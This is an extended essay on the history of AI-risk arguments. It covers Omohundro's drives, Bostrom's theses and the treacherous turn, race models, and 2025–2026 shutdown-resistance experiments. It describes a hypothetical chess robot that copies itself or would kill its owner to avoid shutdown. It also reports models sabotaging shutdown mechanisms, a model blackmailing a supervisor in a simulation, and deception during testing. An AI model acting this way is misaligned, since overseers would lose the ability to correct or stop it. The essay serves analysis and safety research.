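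He illustrated the second step with Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Its designers can't simply tell it to stop missiles from doing harm, because interceptors sometimes miss and each interception uses two of them, at $50,000 apiece. Many of the incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and would land in a field. Suppose that interception works nine times out of ten and that a rocket has a one in ten chance of doing $10 million of damage. Firing then prevents $900,000 of expected damage for $100,000, which is a good bargain. If the rocket has only a one in a thousand chance of doing that damage, firing prevents $9,000 and is a waste. (The odds and the damage are invented.)

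Economists express such trade-offs with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. An agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes act inconsistently. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink he started with. Omohundro reasoned that nobody would want such inconsistency in a machine that protects lives, so designers would try to make it maximise expected utility.

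Machines could only approximate the best plan, because finding it by brute force would take too much computation. A machine with ten possible inputs and ten possible actions at each of ten moments would need about 10^21 steps. Omohundro argued that approximate maximisers would still have the same instrumental goals as exact ones once they were powerful enough, and that weaker ones would be driven to gain resources until they could act on those goals.

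Iron Dome is a good example of the second step, because it weighs costs, but a poor example of the third. Nobody expects it to resist being switched off, because it only decides which missiles to shoot at and does not predict what its operators might do to it. A machine can acquire an instrumental goal of survival only if it can foresee its own shutdown and has some way of preventing it. The need for speed gives developers no reason to build such a machine. Omohundro adds in his slides that rivals also gain by acting smarter and being confusing. This is a better reason, because outwitting an enemy requires a broad understanding of what people will do.

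### The chess robot

Omohundro's main example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function counts only the chess games it wins against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that maximises expected wins has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. This is a problem for the answer roboticists often give when onlookers ask whether a robot is safe, which is that they can always unplug it.

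Suppose the robot would win 10,000 games over the next ten years if left alone, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will unplug it for good tomorrow. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the robot does | Chance that it keeps running | Wins if it keeps running | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Copies itself to another computer, which takes the time of 100 games | 95% | 9,900 | 9,405 |
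| Kills its owner, and risks being caught and destroyed | 80% | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The robot compares the numbers in the last column and copies itself. It doesn't need to hate its owner or fear death to do this. If it could not copy itself, it would kill the owner, because 8,000 is more than 5,000 and the calculation doesn't include the owner's death. Its designers could count a human death as a loss of a million games. That would rule out the murder but not the copying, so they would also have to anticipate every other harmful action, or find a general rule that covers the ones they miss.

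The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to steal, since more computing power would improve its play and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Suppose breaking into a data centre could double its wins to 20,000, with a 30% chance of being caught and destroyed. If nobody is threatening to unplug it, the robot gets 10,000 wins by staying honest and an expected 14,000 by breaking in. If the chance of being caught rises to 60%, the break-in yields only 8,000 expected wins, so the robot stays honest. Policing can therefore deter even a machine with no scruples, though it will deter less as the machine gets better at avoiding capture.

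Omohundro called these instrumental goals "drives" and listed several more. The robot would resist an attempt to make it also play draughts, because it would then play less chess. It would use its resources more efficiently and redesign itself to play better, which might start an intelligence explosion. He thought the resulting robot would behave "like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

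The robot's incentive to avoid being unplugged depends largely on how far ahead its goal reaches. A robot that scored only the game in progress would have no reason to avoid being unplugged afterwards. The loss from unplugging is so large in the table because the goal covers ten years, and designers may be able to choose a shorter period.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument and explained it to his friends, while people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object. The inference is simple, but it is harder to tell whether real machines will resemble the chess robot.

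### Why intelligence need not bring good aims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a machine could be clever enough to outwit its owner and still value chess above a human life. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

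This is close to Hume's view, which Chalmers had also found more plausible than Kant's. But Bostrom argued that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that there are moral facts and that anyone who fully grasps them will want to act on them. A machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be superb at planning. Some philosophers would call it irrational, but it would be just as dangerous.

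The thesis is only about what is possible, not how often developers would end up with a machine that has bad goals. Bostrom noted that it also does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy, though he thought a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than anything like human values. That was reasonable when people imagined programmers writing the goal by hand, but it is less obvious for systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing.

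Bostrom's second thesis, "instrumental convergence", is a more careful version of Omohundro's drives. Some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

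He added that for software that can copy itself, the survival of a particular machine may matter little as long as something with the same goal continues, and that an agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals may not find it worthwhile to seize more resources. But a modest goal is not automatically safe. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it valued.

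### Whether real machines maximise anything

All of this assumes a machine that pursues its goal as far as it can. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, attacked the idea that such systems would always treat their goals as justifying the means. The philosopher David Thorstad, who had also criticised Chalmers's argument, developed a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He wrote that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Power may be useful to a machine that does not pursue it, and it is a much bigger step to claim that a machine would pursue power until humanity had permanently lost control.

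Omohundro could accept most of this. He defined a drive as a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it, and he wanted developers to build in goals that do so. He and Thorstad therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to give a machine moral constraints. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, already far from the best language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This counts against the old idea that such machines would follow their instructions literally and miss what was left out. It is much weaker evidence of how a system would act, because a model gives up nothing by giving the right answer in a conversation.

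In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defended Omohundro. He imagined an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly chosen goals, to represent our ignorance of a future machine's goals. He found that power, suitably defined, is more likely than not to be useful to such an agent. But he also proved that many options cannot be ranked by power until we know the agent's goals. A ship and a laboratory, for instance, give their owners different kinds of power. His first finding is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case people fear most.

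Tarsney assumed that the agent was a maximiser and did not try to prove that real agents would be. He was sceptical of the usual argument that enough training must produce maximisers because all other agents, like the tea drinker, can be tricked into guaranteed losses. Omohundro's argument from competition does not show that real agents would be maximisers either. Rivals have good reason to want a machine that pursues its task persistently, but a machine that robs banks to improve its chess would be a liability to its owner too.

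Another objection is that the wish to dominate is an evolved trait and not a part of intelligence. People compete for status because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but nobody has to build this drive into a machine. Bostrom agreed with the premise, writing that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury, reputation or its own survival for their own sake. But he replied that it could still value survival as a means to something else, just as people buy petrol only to run their cars. This reply works for the chess robot, which has no pride to defend. However, it assumes that the machine has a goal that reaches into the future and pursues it hard, so it depends on the answer to the first objection.

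### Shutdown tests on recent models

By 2025 researchers could test real systems. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. In one setting, they did this up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Other models rarely or never did, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference.

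Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown entirely once the instructions explained how to allow it. The models also complied when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. This is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive and suggests that many of the refusals came from conflicting instructions.

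A larger test gave much lower rates. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded software tasks and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the kind of task. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%. Without a way to check, that model's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%.

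Many of the models that carried on gave no reason. Others responded that the task came first or was nearly finished, which resembles the chess robot's reasoning, though such explanations may not reveal the real cause. Another common reason was that the request to stop looked suspicious. This can be a sensible worry, because an enemy could easily disable a weapon that obeyed fake requests. One model that nearly always obeyed genuine requests also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had hidden in its files.

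Other experiments looked for self-preservation bias without asking a model to stop. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) asked 23 models to judge whether a newer system should replace an older one, with each model playing first the old system and then the new one. Most models let their role override the merits of the upgrade in more than 40% of cases. A team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models sometimes disabled shutdown processes to protect other models as well. In a simulation that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown.

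These results make it hard to claim that software never resists being turned off. But they only partly support Omohundro's argument, because the resistance varied widely between models and often disappeared when people gave clearer instructions. It also did not clearly increase with ability. In the maths test, three of the most capable models resisted most, but in the test by Biyani and colleagues, a fairly small model that anyone can download had the highest average rate of resistance.

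### Building safe systems in stages

Omohundro believed that people could avoid the danger. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) he compared the task to building a stone arch. An unfinished arch collapses without support, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch was finished and stable. Developers would similarly start with limited AI systems that they had mathematically proved safe, then use these to design more powerful systems and prove those safe too.

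The first systems would provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down under specified conditions and limit their own self-improvement. These restrictions are aimed at the drives. For example, a chess robot that cannot run on other people's computers gains much less by breaking into them.

A proof about a machine is reliable only if it describes the machine accurately. Omohundro cited researchers who had extracted a secret key from a program supposedly isolated from theirs by studying the traces it left in hardware that both programs shared. A proof that ignored the shared hardware would have missed this weakness. A machine with a motive to break its restrictions would search for such gaps, so he also wanted to give it goals that favoured obeying the restrictions. Developers would then have to specify those goals correctly, a problem the proofs were meant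 to make less urgent.

He was nonetheless confident that control was possible. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (2015) he wrote that even a quantum computer the size of the universe, running since the big bang, could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key. But a machine that cannot guess a key might still steal it or persuade someone to hand it over, which is how Vinge and Chalmers expected a confined superintelligence to escape. Omohundro also called existing computer systems "woefully inadequate" for the challenge.

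The remedy is also in tension with the first step of his argument. Omohundro admitted that safe systems need more resources than harmful ones to keep up, because the harmful ones operate without restrictions. If rivals are racing, whoever stops to build the scaffolding will tend to fall behind. His answer was an infrastructure that would detect harmful systems early and stop them, perhaps with pervasive surveillance, but the rivals would have to agree to build it.

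### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (October 2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled mathematically how much safety several teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

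A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the teams' "enmity". At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is its Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both choose a safety of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. This adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff, because a winning team avoids disaster 80% of the time and a loss is worth nothing. The cut also makes disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where the team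 would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger, so both teams cut safety until it reaches 0.5, where the two effects are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Both teams end up worse off, because each now has a one in four chance of building a successful AI, whereas it would have had a one in two chance if both had stayed completely safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, beating the rival is worth half as much, and neither team gains by cutting safety at all.

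The table gives the chance of disaster for the same two teams in all three of the situations that the authors considered.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when the teams don't know how close it is, which surprised the authors. Suppose both teams know their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing a safety just below 0.2. That would give the weaker team almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, so that the other team would have to go below zero to win. A disaster is then 70% likely. Teams can't calculate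 such moves without knowing how close the race is.

At enmity 0.5, the two teams are safer when they know everything than when each knows only its own capability. The body of the paper acknowledges such cases, but its abstract oversimplifies the result by saying that the danger increases the more the teams know. Adding teams usually makes matters worse. With five ignorant teams at enmity 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. The risk falls if skill counts for more than recklessness, or if teams build trust or merge.

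The model derives these results from its assumptions and contains no data about real developers. The most doubtful assumption is that less safety always brings a team closer to winning. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, pointed out that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work. For example, a missile that hits an army's own planes gives that army no advantage. The model fits precautions that only slow a team down, such as months of extra testing for failures that might never occur.

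Its advice about ignorance may also be wrong for armed rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) applied the competition argument to the United States and China and warned that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control over the machines. They argued that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both countries might go to war believing they could win. Secrecy could therefore make war more likely, even if it slows cuts to safety. They also wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case American talk of a race might help start one.

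Neither paper's argument depends on the AI being a weapon. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* could be companies, and the cause of the disaster in the model is unspecified. Omohundro's chess robot is also unarmed. He showed how military rivalry might lead to dangerous machines, but he did not argue that weapons which merely select their own targets could end humanity.

### Reception in the press and the military

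Publicity for the paper left out this distinction. The journal's publisher promoted the paper in April 2014 with a press release, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), comparing it to the plot of *The Terminator* and warning that a chess computer could be "a very sore loser". In *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014), Omohundro linked to seventeen articles in five languages and reported that the paper had become the journal's most downloaded ever. He noted that most of the coverage was about the dangers and only some of it discussed his remedy.

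The defence press took Omohundro's paper seriously. In *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising*, published by the news site Defense One, Patrick Tucker quoted the passage about unplugging and summed it up as a rule that the more logical a robot is, the likelier it is to fight you to the death. He then connected this to the US military's interest in sending more lethal autonomous systems into contested areas. The connection is looser than he suggested, because a weapon can select its own targets by fixed rules without any model of its own future, and such a weapon has no reason to resist being switched off.

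A year later, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) took up the argument in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. They gave an example of each of Omohundro's drives that an officer might recognise. To save energy, an AI might shut down a power grid that it hardly needed but people depended on. To get better communications, it might manipulate financial markets and use the profits to lease satellite capacity. They also observed that US Cyber Command was preoccupied with human hackers and did not explicitly plan for artificial agents.

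They called themselves cautiously optimistic and allowed that superintelligence might never arrive. They thought a country would struggle to hold back AI research on its own, and compared this to China's failed attempt to keep gunpowder secret. They mainly recommended that the Defense Department set up a working group to study AI and goal-driven agents and report to policymakers. They also wanted research on how to write ethics into machines. They did not propose banning autonomous weapons or slowing development, although Omohundro had named military competition as one of the main causes of the danger.

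## The 2014 warning by Hawking and colleagues, and Nick Bostrom's book

In April 2014, the month when the press discovered Omohundro's paper, four scientists took a similar worry to a much larger public in a short Huffington Post article. They were the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Independent published a nearly identical version in May, under a headline that named only Hawking. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas, and the four warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history".

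Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all advisers to Cambridge's existential risk centre (Moss, 2014). In their article, they complained that little serious research on the dangers went on outside non-profit institutes. They named four, including the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded that year. They were therefore partly promoting their own organisations, though few other people did this work.

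### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

The four scientists sorted the effects of AI by how soon they expected them. In the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic disruption. Further ahead, machines might repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had described, until they could outwit financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people couldn't understand.

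Hawking and his colleagues reported that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, but did not argue against the weapons themselves. Their report overstated the UN's position, since Heyns had asked for a moratorium. Stop Killer Robots' *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* quotes their article up to the mention of the treaty and stops before the discussion of superintelligence. A reader could easily have concluded that autonomous weapons might end humanity, which the article doesn't claim.

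The best-known sentence of the 2014 warning states that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". A dictator and a democracy would use a drone that picks its own targets to kill different people, but each would get roughly what it wanted. If a superintelligence pursued the wrong goal, it would hardly matter which of them had built it.

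The questions of who controls a machine and whether it can be controlled overlap more than this suggests. People can lose control of quite simple machines, as they did in 2003 when Patriot batteries destroyed friendly aircraft while their crews were nominally in control. If people did learn to control a superintelligence, who they were would matter more than ever, because one government or company might be able to dominate everyone else.

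The four scientists argued that superintelligence was possible because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to perform more advanced computations than the particles in a human brain do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the brain is the best possible computer, but it proves very little else. No physical law forbids a railway tunnel under the Atlantic either, but nobody is building one. A forecast would need evidence that people can find the right arrangement of particles, that they will do so within some period, and that the result will be hard to control.

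The article supported the second of these with self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and heavy investment by competing companies. These were real signs of progress, but nobody knew how much more was needed. The scientists also asked how we would respond if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, a case in which we would surely prepare. The aliens give an approximate arrival date, however, and nobody had comparable information about AI.

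### Why Russell took up both issues

Russell mattered most to other AI researchers, because he had co-written the field's standard textbook. According to *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, a report of a later lecture, the textbook's last chapter was already called "What if we succeed?" in 1994, twenty years before he started to warn the public. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop on the long-term effects of AI and came away thinking that most of his colleagues weren't interested.

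Two months before the Hawking article, Russell explained his reasons to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into the subject, whose notes are titled *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He thought the case for waiting was weaker than five or ten years earlier, because many areas of AI were advancing fast and even a marginal improvement to an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars. He expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, as had happened with nuclear weapons, and thought regulation might not keep up easily. Many colleagues took talk of risk as an attack on their field. He replied that society would tolerate advanced AI only if it seemed safe, so reckless deployment would forfeit the benefits they were working for.

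Russell also changed his mind about what the field should be trying to build. His slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, give the traditional aim as creating intelligent systems, "the more intelligent, the better". Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* reports that he was on the Paris Metro in 2014 when he had the idea that researchers should stop giving machines a fixed objective. De Quetteville writes that Russell had come to believe the whole field had made a profoundly dangerous mistake.

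Russell explained the mistake that November in an online discussion, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, republished part of his comment. If a machine's objective leaves out something people care about, the machine will often push that thing to an extreme, because the objective doesn't penalize doing so. Russell alluded to King Midas when he wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Tegmark gave the example of a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, which delivers its passenger "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The objective includes only travel time, so the car would take a bend at any speed that saved a second without wrecking it.

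Russell became involved with autonomous weapons separately, through Human Rights Watch. He belonged to its Northern California committee, and he recalls that the group emailed him in February 2013 to ask for his support in opposing killer robots (Russell, 2022). The request puzzled him at first because the group had always investigated atrocities committed by humans. He suggested starting with a professional code that told computer scientists not to design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

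Russell later decided that the campaigners' focus on robots that kill civilians by accident was a strategic mistake, because the bigger danger was the number of weapons one person could launch. A flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill someone at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and since nobody has to supervise each one, a small group could release them all at once. Russell's examples of such mass killing were all the men in a city or all the members of an ethnic group, and he did not extend the argument to the whole of humanity.

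Russell himself is therefore the main connection between the two causes. He told GiveWell that autonomous weapons would need only a few existing technologies, and he wrote in 2022 that a conscious, malicious Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films, had never been a real problem. Others kept reviving the idea, as in the 2014 blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, which reprinted part of the Hawking article.

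### The speed of a takeoff

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. Much of it develops arguments from his earlier papers, including the one on instrumental goals. It also gives a fuller account of what might happen between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, a period he called the takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI fairly soon.

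He summed up the speed in a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort ÷ difficulty of improvement

Bostrom called the effort put into improving a machine "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". At first people supply nearly all the effort. As the machine improves, it can do more of the work, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

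Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and a team of people supplies a design effort of 1. The team takes a year to raise the machine's intelligence by one unit. If the machine does the designing, its effort equals its intelligence. To keep the arithmetic simple, its effort and the difficulty of further improvement change only when its intelligence doubles.

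| Intelligence reached | People design, constant difficulty | Machine designs, constant difficulty | Machine designs, difficulty halves with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 7 years | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 16 | 15 years | 4 years | 1.875 years |
| 1,024 | 1,023 years | 10 years | 1.998 years |

Going from 4 to 8 means adding four units, which takes the people four years. A machine with an effort of 4 needs one year, or three months if the difficulty has fallen to a quarter. The machine's intelligence grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant. If the difficulty keeps falling this way, every doubling takes half as long as the last and the total time never reaches two years, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

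But the difficulty might also rise. If it doubled each time the machine's intelligence did, it would cancel out the machine's extra effort, and progress would be as slow as in the column where people do the designing. The formula can describe any takeoff, fast or slow, so it can't predict one until somebody measures the difficulty. Chalmers left the same gap in his argument, though Bostrom makes it easier to see.

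Bostrom gave reasons to expect that machines near the human level would be easy to improve. One missing insight might be holding back a system that was otherwise ready. There might already be far more computers than the first human-level program needed, so its owners could immediately run it faster or make many copies. And a machine that had just learned to read with understanding could quickly absorb everything on the Internet. But developers have since trained language models on much of the public Internet while the models were still far from superintelligent, so most of that knowledge will not give a later machine a sudden boost.

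People might also lose control of machines gradually, without a fast takeoff. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how people could hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines are cheaper and better. After a while, the machines would be very hard to replace, even if they stopped obeying. Someone who rejects Bostrom's fast takeoff would still have to answer this argument.

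### How a lead could become a decisive advantage

Takeoff speed matters because it affects how much a small lead is worth. Suppose two projects follow the same path in the table and one is six months ahead. With constant difficulty, the leader reaches 1,024 when its rival is at 768, so it is a third more intelligent. With falling difficulty, the rival is still just below 4 when the leader reaches 1,024, so the leader is more than 250 times as intelligent. If people do all the designing, the lead soon becomes trivial, with the leader at 16 and the rival at 15.5.

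Bostrom noted that rivals in past technological races were often a few months to a few years apart. The United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. A takeoff that lasted days would therefore probably finish before anyone caught up. The winner could then have a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough superiority to dominate the world completely.

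The atomic bomb is also a reason for doubt, because the United States alone had it for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom discussed this case and suggested that a machine might be less hesitant. People fear failure and disagree among themselves, whereas a machine that maximises expected utility might take the risk. His argument assumes that the machine is such a maximiser and that it can turn great intelligence into power faster than others can react.

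Bostrom thought a state would probably nationalise a project on its territory if it believed the project was close to a takeoff. It might try to acquire a foreign project by theft, bribery, threats or war, and might destroy the project if that failed. His version of the competition claim adds a danger that *Racing to the Precipice* left out, which is that fear of losing could lead one state to attack another before any superintelligence exists. In the paper's model, rivals harm each other only by cutting safety. Bostrom wanted developers to commit early to building superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, because such a promise is easier to make before anyone knows who will win.

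Bostrom's book describes one scenario in which weapons that find their own targets could cause human extinction. A superintelligence prepares in secret, then releases nerve gas or "mosquito-like robots" from tiny factories all over the world at once. But the superintelligence chooses the goal and designs the robots, and Bostrom added that it could probably think of something more effective. He didn't argue that the drones armies were developing in 2014 could lead to extinction.

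### Why testing might not reveal bad aims

Bostrom argued that testing a machine in a safe place, and releasing it only if it behaved well, could fail if the machine was clever enough to understand the test. If it had aims that its developers would reject, it would have good reason to cooperate until it was too strong to stop. He called the moment when it changed its behaviour the "treacherous turn".

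Suppose that one machine in ten has bad aims, and that a test exposes nine in ten of the bad ones as long as they are too simple to pretend. A machine that passes then has about a 1% chance of being bad. If the bad machines can all pretend perfectly, every machine passes, and the chance is still 10%. The developers have learned nothing, although the test results look better than before. (The figures are invented.)

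Bostrom's story of how this could happen begins with the kind of accident that Human Rights Watch feared. A driverless truck crashes, or a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators find that the AI made an error of judgement. Developers build more capable systems, which make fewer mistakes. After decades of this, everyone believes that smarter AI is safer, and they apply that belief to the first machine for which it is false.

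One weakness in the story is that a machine would probably try to deceive people before it was good at it, and the clumsy attempts would give a warning. Recent experiments partly fit this, since the language models that interfered with their own shutdown did so where researchers could see it. But researchers can only count the deceptions they catch, and developers who simply train a model until the visible attempts stop may be left with one that deceives them more skilfully.

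### Hawking and Musk in the headlines

In August 2014, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Musk then gave $10 million to Tegmark's institute for research. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* traced both men's warnings to Tegmark's initiative, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had named Bostrom's book as his source.

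Neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher, so their statements were evidence that intelligent outsiders found the argument convincing but added no new evidence for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, regretted that the public mostly heard that Hawking found AI scary. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI complained that commentators were echoing or dismissing Musk instead of reading Bostrom's book. Several critics who replied in late 2014 and 2015 were also responding to the headlines.

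### Objections about motivation

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed Bostrom's book in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014. Since 1980 he had argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. He held that a machine's operations count as computation only because conscious people interpret them that way, just as a banknote is money only because people treat it as money. The Hedgehog Review (2014) describes his comparison with hearts. An artificial heart pumps blood but a computer model of a heart does not, and in the same way a program that simulates thought has no beliefs or desires. Searle concluded that a superintelligent computer could not set out to destroy us, because that would take a real malicious motive, which requires consciousness.

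Hibbard (2014) replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that Searle had this backwards, since the danger lies in what a machine does, as Chalmers had also argued. Searle had already granted that behaviour is all that matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess, but insisted that malice is different. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require malice, and his book explicitly makes no assumption about whether a superintelligence would be conscious. MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, controls a knight that can crush them. They would care about how well Deep Blue plays, whether or not it knows that it is playing.

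Searle's view of consciousness may be right, and progress in AI has not settled the question. But his conclusion about safety doesn't follow from that view. He also wrote that it is easy to imagine people programming robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight". He found such a weapon easier to picture than a dangerous superintelligence, although he didn't say how anyone could build enough robots to cause extinction.

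Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made a more practical objection in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He argued that a machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of people to be evil towards them. He thought the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot, yet it does not know that humans exist and treats a foot like any other obstacle.

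A machine can do great harm without knowing that people exist. MIRI gave the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. But Brooks was right that such a program could not defeat people who were trying to stop it, and Knight Capital's staff did stop theirs. A machine must understand people to outwit them, and in 2014 no machine came close to understanding them. Language models now predict what people will think and do well enough to persuade and deceive them, so this obstacle is much smaller than it was.

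Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in December 2014 that the pessimists confused intelligence with autonomy. He compared their fear to worrying that a calculator would start doing sums on its own. The distinction is sound. Russell had drawn a similar one for GiveWell between agents, which make decisions, and theorem-provers, which only check whether statements are true. Russell thought theorem-provers were less dangerous because they could do harm only if people acted on their answers.

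But developers were never likely to build only tools that work like calculators. A system that carries out a task by itself is worth more to its owner than one that waits for instructions, which was the first step of Omohundro's argument. Companies now sell such AI agents, so Etzioni's point is still valid as advice about what to build, but it no longer describes what people are building.

### Objections about timing

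Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. He pointed out that people had been building aeroplanes for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that faster computers had not been enough to make this possible. He also cited a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than amateurs and that both groups tended to predict it would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

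Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, answered that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody knows that it is centuries away. Russell recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting power from it as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This is a good warning against confident dismissals, but it is a single case that Russell chose because the expert was wrong. Optimists were wrong about many other technologies, such as fusion power stations.

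Bostrom had not said that superintelligence was near, either. MIRI quotes him as thinking that surveyed AI researchers gave too little weight to late dates. He wanted safety work to start early because building a safe superintelligent machine might take longer than building an unsafe one. If an unsafe one takes 200 years and a safe one takes 250, 200 years of warning are not enough.

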